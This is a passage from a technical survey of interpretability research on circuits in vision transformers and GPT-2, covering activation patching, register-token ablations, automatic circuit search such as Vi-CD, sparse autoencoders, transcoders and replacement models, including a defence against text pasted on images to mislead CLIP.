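| Token of the object that was added or removed | Early | Poorly |
| Token of the object present in both images | Middle | Weakly |
| Class token | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy |

The second row is surprising because replacing an object with the same object shouldn't affect the count. In the middle layers, the object's token must therefore contain some information about the rest of the image. That information is rough. When Huang and Chang copied one object's token from an image of four objects into an image that contained only that object, the answer rose from 1 to 2. It never reached 4, even when they also copied the tokens of two more objects.

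The probes could decode the count from the class token by the middle layers, although copying that token there didn't change the answer. In the final layers, they could also decode it from the objects' tokens, but copying those had no effect either.

Part of this mismatch follows from the architecture. After the last attention layer, an image token can't affect the answer, because the classifier uses only the class token. When researchers copy the class token from one image to another in a middle layer, later heads keep adding information to it from the second image's tokens. This result shows that the class token's early count doesn't determine the answer by itself, but the model may still use it. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation and call it preliminary. They tested only one model on 20 pairs of very simple images.

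Later layers can also overwrite a change. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swaps a direction that encodes scene depth. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later, while a swap at layer 1 kept only 12%. The remaining layers partly recompute depth from other information, so intervening on a single direction can fail even if the model normally uses that direction.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, chose which layers to patch with this mixing in mind. To find which parts of a photograph support a label such as "cat", they copy an image token's activations into a run on a blank image and record the score for "cat". They copy the neighbouring tokens' activations too, because one token often carries too little information. They stop two-thirds of the way through the model because image tokens attend mainly to their own object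 at first but later take in more of the background. On three of four large models, their maps identified the areas that most affected the prediction better than ten earlier methods did.

### How CLIP recognises abstract concepts

An icon can represent an abstract concept such as anger, which has no appearance of its own. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models recognise such concepts through metonymy, in which one thing stands for a related one, as fire stands for anger. The paper tests this on CLIP and DINOv2 with icons of this kind.

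Unlike the other studies here, theirs does trace connections, but between learned features instead of heads. For every MLP, they trained a transcoder that imitates it with 49,152 features (a later section explains the technique). The strength of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} ,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations. Starting from the score for the right concept, they kept the positive edges and divided the credit for the score among the features at each step back.

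GPT-5-nano listed what was visible in each icon, and each feature was named after the words whose presence correlated with its activity. In CLIP, most of the credit was in the early and middle layers. Colours and simple shapes dominated at every depth, but the share of objects, abstract ideas and written words gradually grew with depth. CLIP processed icons that spelled out the concept through a separate route, which ran from simple visual features to text.

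Three annotators examined 300 links between a high-credit feature and its concept. Among the links on which a majority agreed, they judged 45.6% to be metonymic and 74.6% to have some specific relation to the concept. The share with a specific relation was 22.9% for deliberately mismatched pairs.

Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At one noise level, disturbing the features that carried half of the credit cut the right concept's probability about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. To nearly restore the concept's score, they had to keep the most active 3 to 4% of the features outside the circuit as well as the traced features.

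These experiments are good evidence that the high-credit features matter, but weaker evidence for metonymy. The noise affected many features at once, so it didn't test whether fire in particular supports "angry". The labelling rule also names features only after things visible in the current icon, so an icon with a flame will tend to produce a path that includes "fire", even if the feature responds to something less specific. And the transcoders aren't very sparse, since they keep 1,024 features active at a time to rewrite a vector of 768 numbers.

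### Register tokens and the problem with zero

The choice of replacement value can change an ablation's conclusion even more in vision transformers than in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier. Large vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few background tokens, which makes those tokens less useful for describing their own part of the image. Some newer models therefore have register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any part of the image, where the model can store this information instead.

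In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the four registers after every layer in two models. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' outputs to name the object in a picture and to label each part of a scene (segmentation).

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 with registers: naming | DINOv3: naming | DINOv3: segmentation |
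|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Their averages over many images | 67.0% | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% |

DINOv3 works just as well with registers from a different image, so the damage caused by setting them to zero does not show that they store vital information about each image. The later layers seem to need vectors of the usual kind in those positions, and zeros are so unusual that they disrupt everything that follows. Larger versions of both models gave the same result.

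The replacements did change DINOv2's internal states. The similarity between its image tokens before and after was about 0.95, where 1 means no change in direction. In DINOv3 the similarity was 0.998, so the replacements hardly changed that model's internal states and the test is less demanding. Parodi and colleagues also point out that they kept the models' weights fixed, and that registers might matter more after further training.

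By contrast, replacing the class token with its average reduced naming accuracy to 0.1%, the same as replacing it with zeros. This is expected, because the class token has to describe the particular image. Guessing among 1,000 categories would also give 0.1%, so the results can't show which replacement did more damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns about this kind of floor effect, as well as code that removes the wrong quantity and effects that disappear on new data.

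Zeroing can still be informative despite the register result. Hufe and colleagues also set head outputs to zero, but ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same, so their intervention can't have caused general disruption of this kind. Without such a check, a large drop after zeroing is hard to interpret.

### Weak single heads and the comparison with text

In GPT-2, patching one head at a time is often enough to begin tracing a circuit. The same approach found almost nothing in the image encoders of three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) used pairs of images in which two objects swap places, with a question such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the table. They patched each head's output at every image token and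 measured how much of the gap between the two answers this closed.

In the encoders of Ministral and InternVL, no head closed more than 2.5% of the gap. In Gemma, the most any head closed was 5% on left-right and above-below questions. Some heads scored higher on front-behind questions, but Stöhr and colleagues disregarded those scores because Gemma's answers to these questions were only guesses.

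Copying the encoder's whole final output closed 98 to 100% of the gap. This was bound to happen, since the question is the same in both runs and the language part of the model receives the picture only through this output. The result confirms that the encoder supplies the information but doesn't show where in the encoder it arises. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads the information over many image tokens. Alternatively, several heads may write it together, as in the AND arrangement described earlier. Stöhr and colleagues patched only single heads in the encoder, and patching groups of them could help distinguish these explanations.

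The heads in the language part look more like those in GPT-2. The strongest one in Gemma closed the whole gap by itself. Removing a median of 1 head in Gemma, 7 in Ministral and 12 in InternVL eliminated at least 90% of the preference for the right answer. But these heads weren't enough to do the task alone, since Stöhr and colleagues had to keep at least 71% of all the heads in the language part to recover even half of the preference.

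Choosing which tokens to patch is also harder with pictures than with text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares pictures, such as one of a blue banana and one of a yellow banana, in nine vision-language models. Patching only the last token, the usual choice for text, didn't work because the visual information was spread over many image tokens. Patching all the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers.

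Several of the clearest results above come from images designed to avoid this difficulty. Lepori and colleagues and Huang and Chang aligned their objects with the model's grid, and Hufe and colleagues put text in a known place to find the heads they studied. On natural photographs, the best evidence concerns groups of late CLIP heads and the information they add to the class token, such as information about the background or a written word. Removing such a group can change the model's behaviour in the predicted way, which is comparable to the evidence that name movers copy names in GPT-2. But for name completion, Wang and colleagues also traced the signal back from the name movers to heads in the first layers, which none of these studies does for a head in a vision transformer.

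## Automatic search for circuits in vision transformers

Automatic methods can search a whole vision transformer for the connections that the intervention studies did not trace. The first automatic searches in image models found sets of neurons, with only rough estimates of how one neuron affects another. Żukowska and colleagues later adapted the edge-by-edge search used on GPT-2 to vision transformers, calling their method Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery).

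### Searches that return neurons

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind a visual concept from a small set of example images. They scored the link from neuron $m$ to neuron $n$ in the next layer as

$$\text{score}(m,n) = |a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m} ,$$

averaged over the examples, where $a_m$ and $a_n$ are the neurons' activations. A high score means that $m$ is active and that increasing it would also increase $n$. The search picks a fixed number of neurons in the first layer, then the neurons in the next layer with the strongest links to them, and so on. It then goes back and forth through the layers, choosing again, until the selection stops changing.

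In InceptionV1, this method found all four neurons of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, in which detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies feed a car detector. Rajaram and colleagues also trained InceptionV1 to name pairs of things in one picture, such as a sports car and a loafer. Cutting the sports-car circuit removed that concept but left the loafer concept intact, so the model divided its probability roughly equally among all the pairs that include a loafer.

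Rajaram and colleagues also used the method on CLIP to find a circuit that reads text. Removing this circuit raised CLIP's accuracy from 3% to 87% on traffic lights with the wrong colour word written over them. But they don't name the image encoder, and their description of its layers and channels suggests one of CLIP's convolutional versions, so their ablations are not clear evidence about transformers.

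Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, did test transformers. They looked for a path made of one MLP neuron per layer. They required a neuron from every layer because scoring neurons separately had given nearly opposite results in two models with the same architecture, with the important neurons concentrated in different layers. Their search starts at the first layer and keeps adding the neuron that most increases a joint score,

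$$\Big(\sum_{l}\bar w_l\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_{l}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\alpha\bar w_2,\dots)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the probability of the right class, $w_l$ is the activation of the neuron chosen in layer $l$, and $\bar w_l$ is its normal value. The integral raises all the chosen neurons together from zero to their normal values.

This resembles integrated gradients, but it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the neurons on the path instead of only its own, so the score isn't the change in probability that the neurons cause. In one model the average score was 1.01, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The ablations are easier to interpret. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points.

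| Model | Path neurons set to zero | Path neurons doubled | Most active neuron in each layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 16-pixel squares | −2.40 | +2.04 | +0.07 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel squares | −3.81 | +3.06 | −0.15 |
| ViT-L, 32-pixel squares | −5.28 | +5.02 | +0.16 |
| MAE (pre-trained to fill in missing parts of images) | −26.50 | +7.28 | −2.80 |

A path in ViT-B has only 12 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons, so even a loss of 2.4 points is notable. The gains from doubling are less impressive because the search used each image's correct label to find neurons that support it, so this method can't improve the model on images whose labels aren't already known.

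The same problem affects a test in which Wang, Liu and colleagues kept a few important neurons per layer and set the others to zero. They used 40 images of each class to choose the neurons and 10 others to test them. Accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 9.96% for an existing pruning method. But they kept a different set of neurons for each class, so the choice of neurons contained information about the right answer.

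Paths for similar classes tended to use similar neurons, which suggests that the selection reflects something about the image's content. However, the method measures the joint effect of a path's neurons on the output and doesn't test whether one neuron affects the next. Two neurons could produce a joint effect independently.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) tests the links more directly. The method sets a neuron to zero and measures how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. It keeps a link only if the fall is large enough and the two neurons respond most strongly to many of the same images. Each search starts from a neuron whose response to the chosen picture is in the top 1% of its responses across the dataset, and follows links forward until none passes both tests. One picture can therefore yield many circuits. For a picture of a cauliflower,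 one circuit in a vision transformer began with neurons that respond to round things, such as balls and hot-air balloons, and led to neurons that respond to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

The table shows accuracy after Kwon and colleagues removed either the neurons in these circuits or the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Swin-T is a transformer that computes attention within windows of the image.

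| Model | Unmodified | Circuit neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin-T | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter, but random neurons are a weak comparison because the search starts with neurons that respond unusually strongly to the picture. In InceptionV1, Rajaram and colleagues used a stricter comparison, removing the most active neurons. This also did substantial damage, though less than removing the circuit. The transformer experiments removed whole neurons, so they don't test the links between neurons.

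In a user study with 33 people, more than 90% found the links appropriate. This is partly a result of the method, which keeps a link only if the two neurons share many of their top images. The pictures that represent the neurons will therefore usually look related, whether or not the model relies on the link.

Following links only from one layer to the next also misses the direct edges that the residual stream allows between distant layers. None of these methods identifies the attention heads that move information between image tokens. Small changes in the example images can also change which neurons a neuron-based search selects, a separate weakness that *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses.

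### Searching for edges

Vi-CD applies the ACDC procedure to a graph of heads and MLPs. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 images that the model classified correctly, along with their inpainted counterparts from the ForAug dataset, described earlier. The search deletes an edge if replacing its signal with the one from the inpainted image changes the target class's logit too little.

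After the search, they measure how often the model still predicts the right class when only the remaining edges carry the original signal. They set a separate threshold for each class, aiming for as few edges as possible while keeping over 80% of the model's performance.

The inpainted image keeps the background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same signal in both runs. Replacing that signal makes little difference, and the search deletes the edge. This focuses the circuit on the object. But if a model recognises a fish partly from the water around it, information about the water still flows through the deleted edges during every test, because the inpainted image also contains the water. The small circuit is then enough only when the rest of the model supplies the background information.

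Giving each layer's heads a shared input node makes the search practical by leaving only about 2,000 edges to test, but it also makes the circuit less specific. An edge can show that head 3 of layer 2 sends something to the attention block of layer 7, but not which of the 12 heads there uses it, or whether it affects where a head attends or what it copies. In the induction pair, the important edge ran to the key input of one particular head, which this graph couldn't represent.

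### Smaller circuits than EAP-IG

On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. They were about a tenth the size of circuits with similar accuracy from EAP-IG, the best gradient-based method in the comparison. EAP did little better than deleting edges at random. The results on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, followed the same pattern.

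These accuracy figures come only from images of the target class, so a circuit that made the model answer "corgi" for every picture would get a perfect score on corgis. Similarly, a circuit that always favoured "walks" would have passed Africa's test with singular subjects. The most direct check would be to run the corgi circuit on images of other dog breeds, with their own inpainted counterparts, and count how often the model still answers "corgi".

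In a related experiment, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell images of the two classes apart without further training. If each circuit simply pushed the model towards its own class, the merged circuit should have had trouble doing this, so the result counts against the crudest form of the objection. But it doesn't show how one class's circuit behaves alone on images of another class.

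They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes. Most of the edges in these circuits were already in the separate circuits of both classes. Much of a class circuit may therefore be used to recognise objects in general, and the class may depend on the signals that pass through the circuit rather than on which edges it contains.

Accuracy also measures only whether the right class ranks first, so a circuit can score 100% even if the right class's lead over the next class has almost disappeared. The search uses only images that the model classified correctly, so the circuits don't explain the model's mistakes.

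Vi-CD also uses far more compute than EAP-IG in this comparison. It must test every edge at least once, which takes about 2,000 runs on the 128 images, while EAP-IG with ten steps needs about ten forward and backward passes. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge the amount of compute Vi-CD needs as a practical limitation.

Giving EAP-IG more steps probably wouldn't close the gap, since its results hardly differed between three, five and ten steps. Vi-CD uses its extra compute to measure each edge's effect after earlier deletions, whereas EAP-IG estimates all the effects in the intact model, where other edges may compensate. In Khadka's comparison on GPT-2 small, ACDC also needed fewer edges than EAP-IG on most behaviours.

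A fairer comparison would give other methods a similar amount of compute. For example, researchers could use EAP-IG to shortlist edges and then prune those one at a time, or learn a mask over all the edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues did in GPT-2. The Vi-CD experiments included neither. The tenfold difference is good evidence that small circuits exist by this measure, but not that Vi-CD is the most efficient way to find them.

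### Overlap between classes and between runs

The circuits for related classes shared more edges than those for unrelated ones. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlapped most with those for other dogs, especially the Cardigan corgi, and much less with the circuit for a revolver. The revolver circuit overlapped most with those for rifles. Żukowska and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

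The search was run 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, to test how stable the circuits are. Circuits for the same class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 200 edges would share between 150 and about 178 edges. Two random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.05. Pooled across classes, 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start from attention heads were the least stable.

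Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. They suggest treating each search as a draw from a range of plausible circuits. This fits the OR arrangement described earlier, in which the order of deletions decides which of two equivalent edges survives. But similarity also rose steadily as they increased the number of images from 8 to 128, so some of the variation probably comes from small samples. Using more than 128 images might have made the circuits more stable, but they didn't test this.

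### Countering text pasted on images

Żukowska and colleagues also searched OpenCLIP for the circuits that let written words mislead it. They used an image with a word on it as the clean input and the same image without the word as the corrupted input, so the search kept the edges that carry the effect of the text. They did this for 13 words that often misled the model, such as "orange" and "espresso".

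They then tried to block this effect. For each component that sends a signal along a circuit edge, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text, after scaling the activations to length 1. This gave a direction $v$ for every image token. On new images, they removed part of the component's output $h$ along that direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2} ,$$

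where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The maximum leaves the output alone if it points away from the text direction.

The table shows the averages for three ways of adding text. In the bezel attack, the words run along the border of the image. An attack succeeds if the model's top answer is the written word.

| Measure | Large text | Many small texts | Bezel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
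| Accuracy on images with text | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the defence strength that reduces attack success by about 90%, so the size of that reduction is less informative than the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The defences against large and small text each lowered that accuracy by less than 1.5 points, but the bezel defence lowered it by 7.2 points. In all three cases, accuracy on images with text stayed below the model's normal level, so the defence often stopped the model from naming the written word without restoring the right answer.

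Comparisons with other edges support the choice of circuit. Using the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less consistently. Using edges from outside the circuit helped little, and strong interventions up to the middle layers sometimes made the attacks more successful. These tests may still be better evidence about components than about connections, since the method calculates and removes the text direction at the sending component's output.

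Interventions limited to edges into the early layers also worked. This may be because Żukowska and colleagues changed the image tokens as well as the class token, and the image tokens could carry the text before the class token receives it. That would be consistent with the finding by Hufe and colleagues that the written word is hard to read from CLIP's class token until about halfway through the model.

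A second experiment shows why random comparisons are necessary. Żukowska and colleagues used OpenCLIP to match photographs with captions, after inserting words for weapons into some of the captions. Before any suppression, the model ranked an altered caption among its top results for 11.68% of harmless photographs. Suppressing the circuit for "assault rifle" reduced this to 5.15%, but suppressing random edges also reduced it, to 9.09%. Since random edges accounted for about 40% of the improvement, only the rest is evidence for that particular circuit. The revolver and rifle circuits gave similar results.

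### Edges without named roles

Each circuit that Vi-CD finds has a clear label, such as "Pembroke corgi", but its parts do not. Nobody has established whether an edge in the Pembroke circuit carries information about ears, fur, position or something with no simple name. The overlap between the two corgi circuits shows that related classes share connections, but not what those connections do.

These circuits are therefore not yet semantic by the definition used here. An experiment like the one with conflicting name and position signals in GPT-2 could help label their parts. In an image of a corgi, researchers might inpaint only the ears, or change the fur but keep the shape, and then measure which edges respond. Another option, which Żukowska and colleagues suggest, is to look for interpretable neurons within a circuit's edges.

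The neuron searches have the opposite weakness. Their parts are easier to illustrate with pictures, but the searches give little evidence about how those parts connect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses learned features as the parts instead of neurons. In one of its circuits, a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects combine into a feature for background at the bottom. In others, features for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors.

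## Circuits built from learned features

The edges in Vi-CD's circuits are hard to label partly because the nodes are large. An attention head or MLP can do several jobs, so an edge between two of them can carry many unrelated signals. Neurons are smaller, but many also seem to mix unrelated concepts.

Researchers usually explain this by superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, a network can represent each concept with its own direction and have only slight interference between them. The concepts then don't line up with single neurons, so researchers train a second network to find their directions and use these learned features as the nodes of a circuit.

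### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. In the TopK version, an activation $x$ becomes a list $z$ of feature activations, which is usually many times longer than $x$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the directions of the features that remain. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction $\hat x$ and $x$. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but name the features after training by looking at the text or images that activate them most.

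The reconstruction always leaves an error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the error from inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs autoencoders in several layers, which can make the predictions even worse. Researchers therefore often keep the errors in the graph as extra nodes. This preserves the model's behaviour but leaves part of it unexplained.

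*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how features fit into the graph of GPT-2. Ge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of every module that writes to the residual stream, so the vector at any point becomes

$$x = \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_{i} f_i^{S}\, W_{D,i}^{S} + \varepsilon^{S}\Big) + p .$$

$S$ runs over the autoencoders of the earlier modules, $f_i^S$ is the activation of feature $i$, $W_{D,i}^S$ is its direction, and $p$ is the position vector. This is the same running sum that defines the graph of heads and MLPs, except that each component's output is split into features.

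Marks and colleagues introduced circuits of this kind in 2024 as "sparse feature circuits". They estimated the importance of features and edges with gradients, much as attribution patching does for heads. One of their circuits handles subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, where a model must choose "are" after "The keys that the man holds".

Learned features have also changed part of the explanation of how GPT-2 small completes names. Earlier work had described a signal for a name's position. Researchers who trained autoencoders on the model's attention outputs found that the model instead represents whether the name comes before or after the word "and". The two descriptions match in "When Mary and John went to the store", where the first name comes before "and" and the second comes after it.

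### Transcoders and replacement models

MLPs make the edges between autoencoder features hard to interpret. A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on the rest of the input. A gradient measures that effect for one input and may differ for another.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output through a much wider hidden layer:

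$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimises the difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the real output, plus a penalty on the total of the activations in $z$, so that only a few features are active at once. Suppose feature $i$ writes the vector $d_i$ to the residual stream, and feature $j$ of a later transcoder reads along the direction $e_j$. Apart from the scaling by the normalisation step, the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

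$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j) .$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The second factor comes from the weights, like the fixed part of each neuron's contribution in the year-comparison circuit. Researchers can therefore look up which features could affect $j$ before running any text through the model, which Dunefsky and colleagues call input-invariant analysis. They can then check which of those features are active on a given prompt. A connection that passes through an attention head still depends on the prompt, because the prompt affects where the head attends. A strong connection in the weights may also be irrelevant if the first feature is rarely active when the second one matters.

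A replacement model is a model whose MLPs have all been swapped for transcoders. In a *full* replacement model, the transcoders' errors build up from layer to layer. A *local* replacement model adds back the errors for a single prompt, so its MLP outputs on that prompt match the original model's exactly.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers combined replacement models with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single feature can replace what might otherwise be a chain of near-copies in successive layers. For a given prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the errors, the input tokens and the likely outputs. Each edge measures how much one node contributes to another, and the researchers pruned the weak edges.

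### The year comparison, rebuilt from features

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies cross-layer transcoders to the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose this task because earlier researchers had traced the circuit and found that MLPs perform most of the computation. It trained the transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total. About 79 were active at a time. Token accuracy, which in this line of work usually means how often the full replacement model and the original agree on the most likely next token, was 59%. The full replacement model is therefore only a rough copy of GPT-2, and Goodfire analysed the task with the local replacement model.

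Goodfire built the attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, it selected the 16 features that contributed most. It then varied the start year and calculated what each feature added to the logit of every possible end year, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons. The table describes five of the features.

| Start years for which the feature contributes | Effect on the predicted year |
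|---|---|
| Nearly all | Raises years after 12, especially those above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Raises low numbers, lowers high ones |
| Odd years | Raises even numbers, lowers odd ones |

The first feature contributed most to the answer "18". On ordinary text, it is most active before later dates in passages with many years, including one date in Roman numerals. But it pushes towards 62 even when the start year is 90, so it can't make the comparison alone. The fourth feature pushes towards wrong answers on many prompts. The fifth has an unexpectedly broad role on ordinary text, where it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons".

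The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general rule for "greater than". Hanna and colleagues left open which of the two GPT-2's MLPs use, and the new result doesn't settle the question. Goodfire picked the features from a prompt about 1711, which favours features specific to 11, and training a transcoder to keep few features active may also produce narrow ones. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

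Some features also behaved differently in the two tests. The feature that contributes only for start year 11 is active before many numbers under 30 on ordinary text. Goodfire suspects that measuring each feature's direct contribution in isolation misses its interactions with other features. The study didn't ablate or patch the features, so its evidence that GPT-2 depends on them is weaker than Hanna and colleagues' evidence for the MLPs. Its main advantage is that one general procedure produced the features, without new patching experiments for this task.

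### Graphs that don't explain the answer

A circuit can be hard to understand even when its individual features are easy to interpret. Researchers who applied the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small hoped to describe step by step how the model predicted the next token on ordinary prompts. They scored each autoencoder feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction loss, kept the highest-scoring features, and estimated the edges between them. The table shows the top feature for each of five prompts.

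| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Computer code |

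The researchers judged that only the bracket and "question" features matched the model's prediction. The surname feature seems relevant too, although it doesn't explain why the model predicted Jordan. The strongest inputs to both the bracket and "question" features were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. These edges don't explain how the model detected the open bracket or identified the quotation from *Hamlet*.

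The researchers concluded that autoencoders trained separately on each layer give approximations too local for a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary. They didn't test this directly, because they didn't try cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts. Their result is still useful evidence, since researchers more often publish feature graphs that make sense.

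### Replacing attention as well

Transcoders normally replace only the MLPs, so an attribution graph takes its attention patterns from the original run. In the year-comparison task, the graph can show that information moves from "11" to the last token, but not why a head attended to "11". For the same reason, it would omit the most important edge in the induction pair.

In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out a way to replace the whole of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One imitates the MLPs, one imitates the value part of attention, and one reproduces the attention scores from separate query and key features. For one head, with query features $i$ at position $t$ and key features $j$ at position $s$,

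$$\hat q_t = b^Q + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_i, \qquad \hat k_s = b^K + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\,u^K_j, \qquad \hat S_{t,s} = \frac{\hat q_t\cdot\hat k_s}{8} .$$

The $a$ terms are feature activations, the $u$ terms are the directions they write, the $b$ terms are constants, and 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. Multiplying out the last equation gives a term for each pair of features:

$$\frac{a^Q_{t,i}\,a^K_{s,j}\,\big(u^Q_i\cdot u^K_j\big)}{8} .$$

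For an induction head, a large term might pair the query feature "this token is 'cat'" with the key feature "the previous token was 'cat'", which would explain why the head attends to the token after an earlier 'cat'. But nuppal reports 10 to 20 active features per token, so a single attention score can involve 100 to 400 pairs. Each layer of GPT-2 small also has 12 heads, and each head compares many positions. The decomposition will help only if a few pairs account for most of the score.

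An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another approach, training a layer with many simple heads to imitate a normal attention layer. This produced some interpretable heads but only partial progress. The research group OpenMOSS adds sparse attention units to transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. The website Neuronpedia can generate graphs from these models for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include the pairs of features that lead an attention unit to attend to a position.

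### Features in vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into hundreds of tokens, so a graph tracing every feature at every token would be unmanageable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues simplified the problem by following features from one layer's residual stream to the next. They trained TopK autoencoders on three ViT-Base-sized models: a standard classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. They kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation.

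They then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, or about 6,600 in total. They also compared features with neurons without knowing which was which, and repeated the test with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, partly because their features captured things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

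The researchers could interpret the early features only by looking at the squares that activated them, instead of the whole image. One feature in layer 0 responds to an L-shaped corner, but only if the corner falls inside one square. Deeper features depend less on the grid and more on meaning. For example, a feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Kim and colleagues studied two kinds of feature more closely:

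- Curve detectors respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers tested them on artificial images of curves at different angles and found that the detectors in an early layer together covered the full range.
- Position detectors respond to a part of the image, whatever it contains. The researchers found them by measuring how much an image token's position reveals about whether a feature is active. Early detectors respond to particular rows, columns or squares, while later ones cover vaguer areas. Together they cover the whole image.

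### How the residual replacement model finds a circuit

The nodes of the graph are features, averaged over all the tokens in the image, plus an error node for each layer. Each edge connects a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ in the next layer and has the score

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u') ,$$

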